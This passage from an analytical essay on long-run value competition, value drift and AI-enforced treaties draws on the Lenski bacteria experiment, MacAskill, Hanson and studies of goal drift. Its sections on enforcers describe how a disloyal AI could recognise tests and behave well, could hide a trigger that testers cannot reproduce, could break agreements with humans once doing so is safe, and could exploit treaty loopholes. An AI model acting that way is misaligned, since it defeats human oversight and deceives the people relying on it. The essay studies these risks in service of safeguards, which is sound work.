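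Carlsmith admits that he makes his case easier by choosing which value system good values have to compete with. Some possible value system probably has an advantage over good values, but this matters only if somebody creates agents that hold it or selection produces them. He thinks selection does favor such agents, because those who come to value power for its own sake may gain more of it. He also doubts that there is a single scale of competitiveness. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land, so the most successful values could depend on who else is competing.

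### Races that agreements can end

Carlsmith separates two problems that people often confuse. In one, competition leaves everyone worse off than they could have been. If two paperclip maximisers each own 50 galaxies and burn 20 of them in a race, both would prefer a treaty to keep all 50. They may find it hard to trust each other, but better technology for making and checking promises should help.

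A locust wants to burn the galaxies, so it gains nothing from a treaty against waste and may not want to limit an arms race either. Carlsmith concludes that coordination can't solve this second problem. That seems right about the burning but slightly too strong about conflict in general. A war would use up ships and time that a locust could use for expansion, so it might accept a border if its neighbour were strong enough. The neighbour would have to stay strong, because the locust would cross the border as soon as that became worthwhile.

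Defence-dominance would limit the damage, because a locust gains little by travelling slightly faster if borders hold. One reader of the talk put the chance that defenders have the advantage in space at about 80%, and so estimated that ignoring locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value. This is only one person's guess, but it shows how much of the disagreement is about the physics of war.

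If borders don't hold, Carlsmith thinks somebody would have to prevent locusts from existing or stop them from growing. That could mean enforcing limits on reproduction, settlement and weapons, which he admits is frightening. He compares it to Cronus eating his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. The controls could also go wrong, ending in tyranny or a world that never learns anything new. He still thinks the best futures would need a good deal of control, at least over locusts.

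He is less sure that a world of locusts would be worthless. They would have to build spaceships and solve hard problems, so they would probably be highly intelligent, and any mind that can reflect on itself may be conscious. This doesn't reassure him enough to recommend unlimited competition.

### Competition as a source of cooperation

Millidge, who also wrote the analysis of war between galaxies, is more hopeful about competition. In a talk in December 2025, he argued that competition produced human values. People who cooperated could defeat people who didn't, so evolution favoured affection and friendship, as well as anger at cheats, which keeps cooperation going. AI systems that compete with one another might develop similar values for the same reasons.

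He also doubts that competition makes everyone alike. Plankton compete fiercely for sunlight in a fairly uniform ocean, yet no single species has replaced the rest. One reason is that when a species succeeds, others do well by specialising against it. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, because how well a type does depends on how common it is.

Competition can keep a population stable, as a standard example shows. Agents meet in pairs over a prize worth 4. Two peaceful agents split it evenly, and a fighter takes it all from a peaceful agent. When two fighters meet, one wins the 4 and the other suffers an injury worth −12, so they average −4. If a third of the population are fighters, both types average 4/3 per meeting. Fighters do better than peaceful agents when they are rarer than this and worse when they are more common, so competition brings their share back to one third.

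So selection can continue indefinitely without changing the balance between values. Humans might not like that balance, since AI systems could be enormously diverse and still leave no room for humans. Millidge lists conditions under which competition produces cooperative values, and they look much more likely to hold among AI systems than between AI systems and humans.

| Condition | Among AI systems of similar strength | Between humans and much stronger AI |
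|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Holds | Fails |
| Both sides gain from dealing with each other | Probably holds | Weak if AI needs no human labour |
| Agents need ways to stop cheating | Holds, unless they can read each other's minds | Humans could rarely catch or punish a cheat |
| Agents remember how others behaved | Holds | Holds, but AI may not care what humans think of it |
| Good communication | Holds, perhaps better than among humans | Slow |
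| Calculating every case costs too much, so agents follow general rules | Uncertain | Doubtful, because AI might work out when betraying humans is safe |

Millidge thinks rules such as "do not steal" are partly shortcuts, which we follow because we can't work out the consequences of every theft. An AI system that could work them out might cooperate only when cooperation benefited it. It might then keep every agreement with other AI systems but break one with humans as soon as it could do so safely.

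Humans might still benefit indirectly. Millidge points out that an agent can be stronger than any other and still weaker than all the others together. If several AI blocs were each weaker than the rest combined, one that betrayed humans could lose the others' trust. This would protect humans only if the other blocs took the betrayal as a warning that they might be treated the same way. They might not, since most people who are kind to their friends and honest in business eat meat, and few of their friends trust them less for it.

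### Bacteria in a constant environment

An experiment with bacteria gives some evidence about whether selection eventually stops changing a population when its environment stays the same. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, from the same ancestral strain. Every day, researchers move a hundredth of each population into fresh liquid with a small, fixed amount of glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, over about 6.6 generations, before the glucose runs out. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze a sample so they can later revive old bacteria to compete with new ones. They measure fitness as the ratio of the two competitors' growth rates.

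In 2013, Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations. With w for fitness relative to the ancestor and t for the number of generations, the curves were

w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431) and w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950.

The first curve cannot rise above about 1.7. The second, called a power law, rises more and more slowly but has no upper limit, and it fitted the data better. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, then tested both curves on later bacteria, using more than 1,100 new contests. They could test only nine of the twelve populations, partly because one had evolved to feed on citrate, another ingredient of the liquid.

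| Gain in average fitness | Generations 40,000–50,000 | Generations 50,000–60,000 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted by the curve with a limit | 0.8% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Predicted by the power law | 2.1% | 1.7% | 3.9% |
| Measured | 2.4% | 2.7% | 5.1% |

The bacteria clearly did better than the curve with a limit allowed, and somewhat better than the power law predicted. This is good evidence that adaptation had not ended after 60,000 generations in a constant environment. It can't show that adaptation will never end, since another curve with a much higher limit might fit equally well. The exact numbers also depend on how fitness is defined. Fink and Manhart show that switching between measuring it per generation and per growth cycle can even change which of two mutants ranks higher.

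If the power law holds, progress becomes extremely slow. Fitness would reach twice the ancestor's level after about 286,000 generations, or some 120 years at the present pace, and four times the ancestor's level after about 420 million generations, or 175,000 years. Lenski's *What is adaptation by natural selection?* (2017) attributes the slowdown to useful mutations helping less in bacteria that are already fit, and to competition between lineages with different useful mutations.

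A small advantage can still be enough for one variant to replace a whole population. A mutant that is only 1% fitter than its rivals would go from one in a million to half the population in about 300 days. Similarly, one group in a mature civilisation might displace another because of a difference too small to count as an invention.

A change of environment greatly speeds up selection. *Antibiotic susceptibility of Escherichia coli is affected by evolutionary history* (2026) reports that bacteria short of nitrogen became 56% fitter in 1,000 generations, a gain that took at least 20,000 generations in Lenski's experiment. Bacteria that spent 1,000 generations in the same conditions as Lenski's showed no significant change, though any gain may have been too small to detect. If new technology affects selection among values as a new environment affects selection among bacteria, selection among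 values should become much weaker once invention ends.

The experiment also supports Millidge on diversity. *Evolution and stability of complex microbial communities driven by trade-offs* describes two types, one forming large colonies and the other small ones, that arose in the experiment and lived together for thousands of generations. Both kept evolving, but each kept its main characteristics. Two parties can therefore share a simple environment for a long time while both change, at least when neither can do the other's job as well.

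The comparison between the bacteria and designed agents is weakest for the period after invention ends, because the bacteria were still improving through random mutation and nobody knows how many improvements remained. AI systems could search for improvements deliberately and might exhaust the important ones much sooner. Lenski (2017) also notes that the bacteria reproduce asexually and that genes don't pass between lineages, so a losing lineage can't adopt a winner's methods. The strategy-stealing assumption depends on agents being able to copy each other in this way.

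Bacteria in a daily-transfer experiment can't own anything. They compete each day for a fresh supply of glucose, and a random 1% of them survive to the next day. Agents with secure property would not have to compete this way, and a slow-growing agent could keep what it had for as long as somebody enforced its claim.

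## Value drift and AI-enforced agreements

At technological maturity, an AI system might enforce property claims, but its protection would last only as long as its aims stayed the same. Value drift is change over time in the aims of an agent, population or institution. Selection between agents can cause drift in a population, but the aims of a single party with no competitors can also change.

### Why aims change

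The simplest cause of value drift is an error in storing or copying a goal, such as when a memory chip fails or a copy contains a mistake. This can happen at any level of technology, but better technology makes it rarer.

Learning from experience is harder to guard against. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that people's goals change when they go hungry, when they age, when others press them to conform and when they hear a new argument. An AI system may store its goals in the same patterns as its knowledge, so updating the knowledge could alter the goals. A fixed goal can also come to mean something different. For example, a system whose goal is to protect humans has to decide whether an emulated person counts as one. New inventions raise many questions like this, but new settlements, crimes and quarrels do too, so learning would continue after invention had ended.

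Even without new technology or new facts, an agent may think about its values for a long time and decide that it was wrong. Many people would call this progress, so a party that wanted to prevent drift would have to decide which changes of mind to allow.

Human generations replace one another without any new invention, though inventions could stop this. Karnofsky points out that if nobody aged and a region were already full, its population might hardly change. Developers, by contrast, replace an AI model mainly when they can build a better one, which they could no longer do at technological maturity. Maturity would therefore remove one important cause of value drift in AI, but copying errors, learning and reflection could still cause it.

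Technology could also add a new cause of value drift. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill expects people to become able to edit their own beliefs and preferences precisely. A religious zealot might then choose a faith that no evidence could shake, a sudden change of values that would prevent any later change.

### Keeping an AI system's aims fixed

*AGI and Lock-in* describes how an institution run by AI systems could prevent drift, starting with digital error correction. The simplest version stores several copies of the same data, compares them regularly and restores any copy that disagrees with the majority. If each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of being wrong at each check, and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong in about 0.03% of checks with three copies and about one in 2 billion with eleven. Modern error-correcting codes achieve the same reliability with much less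 storage.

The same idea protects calculations. Several machines perform each step, and the next step uses the most common answer. The number of repetitions needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the calculation's length, so a calculation of 10^24 steps needs about twice as many per step as one of 10^12.

Error correction fails if one event damages all the copies at once, such as a meteor hitting the building that holds them. The institution therefore keeps copies of its data and AI systems in many places far apart, and replaces any that it loses. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

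These precautions protect a system from damage, but it could still change through what it learns. When a difficult case comes up, the institution therefore consults a copy of the original system, restarted from a state saved before any experience could have changed it. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

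The reset copy knows nothing of what has happened since, so somebody has to brief it, and a slanted briefing could bias its verdict. The institution can start several copies, give them the same facts and arguments in different orders, and let some of them advise on how to brief the rest. If the verdict depends on the order, something is wrong. The institution can also give the original an accurate summary of what a more experienced version now wants. If the original is sure that acting on those wishes would break a rule it never wanted broken, the experienced version has probably drifted.

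Majority voting among copies of an AI protects against drift that is effectively random. If each of eleven copies has an independent 10% chance of having drifted, the chance that a majority has drifted is about 0.03%. But if one persuasive argument has a 10% chance of converting all eleven, voting leaves the risk at 10%.

Systems that were constantly reset would be useless for work that requires experience. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests often resetting systems that do short tasks, and having less experienced copies supervise those that do long ones. For example, one system might spend years researching a problem, while a copy that had spent much less time on it approved each new design. The supervisor wouldn't understand everything, but it could stop anything catastrophic.

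*AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that some of this treatment could seriously wrong AI systems if they have moral standing. Humans and AI could also dispute it, since an AI party might not accept constant resets as a condition of a treaty. The human party could not use the same remedies on itself, because nobody can restore a biological person to an earlier saved state.

Finnveden and colleagues are confident that an institution could preserve information and that a dominant one could defend itself, but they are somewhat less certain that its AI systems would keep the right goals. They are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by giving up growth and new ideas entirely. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and they consider a probability of at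 least 20% fairly robust. They concede that they have no arguments that "knowably identify and exclude all possible sources of drift".

### What tests of AI systems have found

Researchers can't yet test whether an AI system would keep its values for a million years, but they have tested whether it keeps a goal through a long task. *Technical Report* (2025) found that all the AI agents evaluated tended to drift further from their instructions when the task was long and they faced competing goals.

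*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on newer models. Each model managed a simulated hedge fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urged it to reduce emissions instead. Over 30 rounds, the newer models showed no drift apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted. Several continued its drift, and others seemed to recognise the correct goal but pursued it badly. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. Developers have since released newer models, so these particular failures may no longer occur.

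The result matters for resetting as a remedy for drift, because a reset copy also has to take over from a more experienced system. If that system has drifted, the copy might pick up the drift from its records. An institution would do better to brief the copy from several independent sources.

Values that a user sets by instruction can also fade. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) instructed models at the start of a 100-turn conversation to be strongly for or against benevolence, and in both cases the effect drifted towards neutral. *Model vs. User* (2026) found that the values a model expresses can shift during a conversation even when nobody steers them. But a conversation doesn't normally change the underlying model, so each new conversation starts from the same place. These findings suggest that resets are useful, but they are much weaker evidence about systems that keep learning permanently.

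Majority votes look less promising, because they can cancel errors that point in different directions but not a bias that all the voters share. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) simulated societies of agents and gave each agent values based on survey data. Even with the model that drifted most, only 6.4% of the agents changed their values by the strict criterion. Yet with every model, the population as a whole moved towards views that emphasise survival and security.

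Human values can drift too. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that discussing a dilemma with a language model temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal interests and away from social ones, even though the model had instructions not to promote any value or recommend an action. The effect may be harmless in a single conversation, but it would matter more if human negotiators relied on AI advice every day, because the human party's aims could then drift without anyone intending it.

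### How small the yearly risk must be

At a constant hazard rate h, an arrangement has an even chance of lasting t years if h equals ln 2 divided by t. For a million years, this gives

h = 0.693/1,000,000 ≈ 7 × 10^-7,

or about 7 in 10 million a year. For a 90% chance, the yearly risk must be about 1 in 10 million. An even chance of lasting a trillion years requires a yearly risk of about 7 in 10 trillion.

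For an arrangement to have an even chance of lasting a million years, its total annual risk of collapse from disasters, drift, accidents, rebellion and everything else would have to stay below 7 in 10 million. The risk Arbesman found for ancient empires, about 0.45% a year, is some 6,500 times too high. Even the estimated existential risk from natural disasters, 1 in 10,000 per century or 1 in a million a year, is slightly too high, and by itself would leave a 37% chance of lasting that long.

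It would also be hard to know whether the risk was low enough. After n years without a failure, an observer can be 95% confident only that the yearly risk is below about 3/n. A thousand such years would therefore rule out yearly risks above 0.3%, but ruling out risks above 7 in 10 million would take more than 4 million years.

Testing many copies of an AI system at once could shorten the wait. A million copies, each tested for a little over four years, would provide the same amount of experience. These tests could reveal sudden failures but not changes that take a thousand years to build up. If the institution reset every system after four years, slow changes inside a system would have no time to develop. Changes in the outside world and situations the testers hadn't imagined would still be risks.

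### A treaty with an AI enforcer

In the bargaining example where one side's chance of winning a war falls from 70% to 40%, both sides would prefer a permanent 70–30 split to war, but the rising side can't credibly promise to honor it. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that AI could solve commitment problems like this one. The parties would design an AI system to uphold their compromise and give it enough military power to do so. The rising side could no longer cut its rival's share when it became stronger, so the declining side would have no reason to fight early.

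MacAskill describes how such a system could enforce a country's constitution or a treaty between countries. Applied to humans and AI, his scheme would work roughly as follows:

1. The two sides agree on a text, including rules for changing it.
2. They build an enforcer that understands the text and aims to uphold it.
3. Each side inspects the enforcer before it has any power.
4. Both sides make sure that all their military and police machines obey the treaty and help to prevent anyone from building machines that don't.
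5. They store copies of the original enforcer in many places, and restart one whenever they need to check the versions in use.

The fourth step is dangerous because it involves a large transfer of power. A side that handed over its weapons first would be at the other's mercy, so the transfer would have to happen simultaneously or in small steps.

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a version for treaties between states that has no central enforcer. Each state's AI agents would follow that state's orders unless doing so would break the treaty. Before acting, an agent would look for provisions that might apply, consider how to interpret them, estimate the chance that its action would breach the treaty, and refuse if that chance was too high. The proposal is meant to prevent "henchmen", its term for agents that break a treaty for their government's benefit without an explicit order, so that the government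 can deny responsibility.

This approach is harder to apply between humans and AI. It would restrain AI agents, but humans can act without them, and an AI party might write its agents' orders and design their successors. *Treaty-Following AI* also warns that a clever agent might look for loopholes, for instance by arguing that the treaty binds only states and so doesn't apply to the agent itself.

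#### What the parties would have to verify

Each side would need to know what computers the other had, what software they ran, and what that software would do. Researchers have made some progress on the first two. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes methods in which one side makes a claim and gives the other enough access to check it. Inspectors might count AI chips, or repeat a computation to confirm the owner's description of it. The aim is to make cheating far harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take over 100 times as long. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses attaching analogue sensors to chips to measure how much computing they do. It also warns that some checks would miss large AI systems that their owners kept secret.

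Humans could not use these methods to learn how an enforcer would behave once it controlled an army. MacAskill thinks that advances in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, could in principle let them find out. But an AI system's stated reasons may not be reliable evidence. *Treaty-Following AI* discusses an experiment in which language models correctly described how to identify a rule of customary international law, but closer questioning showed that they hadn't used that method to reach their own answers.

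The AI side would want assurances too. It could inspect human factories and laboratories but not human intentions, and a new generation of voters might reject a treaty that its grandparents signed. The enforcer would therefore need to be able to hold humans to the agreement as well.

#### Why an AI enforcer is hard to trust

Human judges and inspectors are about as intelligent as the people they deal with. But an enforcer able to control a mature AI population would probably be far more capable than any human, and therefore difficult for humans to test. The tests in *AGI and Lock-in* mostly rely on testers who are at least as capable as the system they examine, because such testers can notice any flaw that would reveal to the system that it is being tested.

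Suppose humans think there is a 10% chance that a proposed enforcer is disloyal. If it passed a test that catches 99% of disloyal systems and always passes loyal ones, that chance would fall to about 0.1%. But if a disloyal enforcer could always recognise the test and behave well, passing would provide no evidence, and the chance would still be 10%.

Some triggers for bad behavior may be impossible to reproduce in a test. For example, a system could behave well until it saw the two prime factors of an enormous number. It could quickly check the factors by multiplying them, but testers might have no way to find them. Interpretability tools might reveal the plan, if they worked on a mind that complex.

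Humans could use AI systems as testers, but they would then have to trust the testers. They could start with a system weak enough for humans to check, use many copies of it to check a slightly stronger one, and continue upwards. Mistakes could accumulate. If each of 20 steps had an independent 99% chance of preserving loyalty, the whole chain would have only about an 82% chance. The process would also have to start while humans could still check the first system.

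A loyal enforcer might also drift along with the AI party if their designs were similar, because an argument that converted the AI party might convert the enforcer too. The parties could use several enforcers with different designs and require them to agree, although more enforcers would mean more disputes about how to interpret the treaty.

The enforcer must also be able to defeat either side, so it would be the most powerful agent in the arrangement. Somebody would need the authority to correct it if its values drifted. If either side could reset it alone, that side could use the power to rewrite the treaty. If a reset required both sides to agree, whichever side benefited from the drift could refuse. If nobody could reset it, any mistake might be permanent. Requiring agreement seems the best of these options, but it works well only if the parties notice the drift before it clearly favours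 one of them.

### Whether every society ends up in a permanent state

The argument that every society eventually enters a permanent state depends on how the yearly chance of entering one changes over time. If the chances in successive years are p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, the probability that a society never enters such a state is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

If the yearly chance of lock-in stays at or above some fixed level, however small, the chance of continuing to avoid it eventually falls towards zero. *AGI and Lock-in* regards this as a solid reason to expect societies to stabilise at least some of their features. Karnofsky similarly argues that a society that avoids lock-in gives later governments more chances to choose it, whereas even a few years under a government that wants lock-in could make it permanent.

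The conclusion fails if the yearly chance of entering a permanent state shrinks quickly enough. Suppose it starts at 0.1% and halves every century, perhaps because the society improves its safeguards against takeovers. The yearly chances then add up to only about 0.2 over all future time, and the society has about an 82% chance of never entering a permanent state. *AGI and Lock-in* replies that if permanent states become very unlikely for good, the society has already stabilised to some degree. This is true but concedes a lot, because the only stable feature might be a rule against making anything else permanent, while control of land, armies and AI systems could keep changing forever.

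The states also have to be permanent. If a society enters stable states at a rate of 0.1% a year and leaves them at 0.01%, in the long run it will spend about 91% of its time in one. An observer would see stability in most centuries, but each stable period would last only about 10,000 years on average.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't predict an arrangement that humans would want, because human extinction is also permanent, or close to it. If a society has a 0.08% chance each year of permanently sharing power and a 0.02% chance of losing its humans, it has a 20% chance of eventually having no humans. The argument implies that societies tend to end up in states that are hard to reverse, and a shared arrangement is easier to reverse than the disappearance of either party. Even shutting down AI systems would be easier to reverse than human extinction, because humans could rebuild the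 systems from stored knowledge. Repeated chances of change therefore put humans at a disadvantage unless a shared arrangement is very secure.

### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill imagines a world government that reaches what he calls "lock-in escape velocity" by using each period in power to secure a longer one. Such a government can stay in power indefinitely if it keeps improving its methods before the existing ones fail, even if none of the methods it starts with would last forever.

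If the first stage lasts ten years and each later stage is twice as long as the one before, seventeen stages cover about 1.3 million years. With a 95% chance of surviving each stage, the government has about a 42% chance of completing all seventeen, and about a 15% chance of completing the 37 stages needed to pass a trillion years. If the risk of failure instead starts at 5% and halves with each new stage, the government has about a 90% chance of lasting indefinitely. Permanent rule therefore requires each stage to be safer than the last as well as longer.

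*AGI and Lock-in* gives several reasons why a gradual start would be easier. A government could spread the expense over time and develop the technology as it went along. It could also decide later what to make permanent, so people who disagreed about values could first agree on temporary security. They might want that security for their own sake, because AI could speed up research and politics so much that wars and changes of power that once took centuries would happen within a lifetime.

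MacAskill thinks escape velocity may already be possible, in which case people could settle a long-lasting arrangement decades or centuries before technological maturity. The framers of the US Constitution protected liberal values that have survived, in modified form, for over 250 years. If the United States led the development of superintelligence and built those values into AI-enforced institutions, the framers would have shaped the very long-term future without advanced technology.

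Past regimes provide little support for this. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, and Scheffer and colleagues found that the risk of a state ending rose during its first two centuries. MacAskill would reply that earlier rulers died, depended on human soldiers and couldn't copy loyal officials. That is fair, but it means escape velocity depends on AI systems staying loyal, which is the least certain part of the case for lock-in.

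Technology would also change fastest during the early stages. A government that had secured itself for ten years might have to survive centuries' worth of inventions in that time. Technological maturity would make the later stages safer by removing one source of surprise, even if the process could begin without it.

Between humans and AI, the process might secure one party's power instead of their agreement. Suppose they sign a ten-year treaty under which AI systems run the police. When it expires, the AI side may be able to demand better terms for the next twenty years, and better terms again for the forty after that, leaving humans with less each time.

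### Hanson's criticism

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a response to MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson argues that MacAskill combines two different processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world. In the other, decentralised competition gradually selects the fittest values. Hanson thinks immortality doesn't make stable values or a takeover likely. He points out that biologists long thought individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete constantly and none rules the rest.

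Hanson considers a takeover plausible only if one AI system very quickly becomes more capable than all of humanity, which he doubts will happen. MacAskill's later essay relies less on this scenario. It allows for a country that locks in its own institutions and keeps a stable share of world power, and for treaties between several powers. A permanent balance would still require strong defences or reliable enforcement, so Hanson's objection narrows the possibilities without ruling them out.

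Hanson's other examples, firms and nations whose values change and software that rots, are good evidence that long life alone doesn't preserve values. They are weaker evidence that resets would fail to preserve them, because no firm can restart its founders from a saved state and ask whether they approve of its latest plan. Software often stops working because the hardware and programs around it have changed, and at maturity such changes might be much rarer. Karnofsky gives the extreme example of a virtual world of digital people that resets itself whenever some important feature changes. Hanson also doubts that AI systems will store their values in a separate component that developers can protect, but *AGI and Lock-in* doesn't rely on such a component, since resets restore the whole system.

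Hanson's strongest objection is to the powers that might be needed to prevent a bad lock-in. MacAskill proposes a "long reflection", in which humanity would spend perhaps many centuries debating its values before making any irreversible choices. Somebody would have to limit competition between nations in the meantime. Hanson fears that a central authority strong enough to do this would be dangerous in itself, and might fix values much sooner than competition would. MacAskill recognises part of the problem in his book. People may need to make some institutions permanent to stop others from making everything permanent, which he calls the lock-in paradox.

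*AGI and Lock-in* suggests an institution that resists every source of change except those its founders endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. People could still change their minds, but somebody would have to count the votes and carry out the result. If AI systems did both, voters would have to verify the systems' loyalty, just as the parties to a treaty would.
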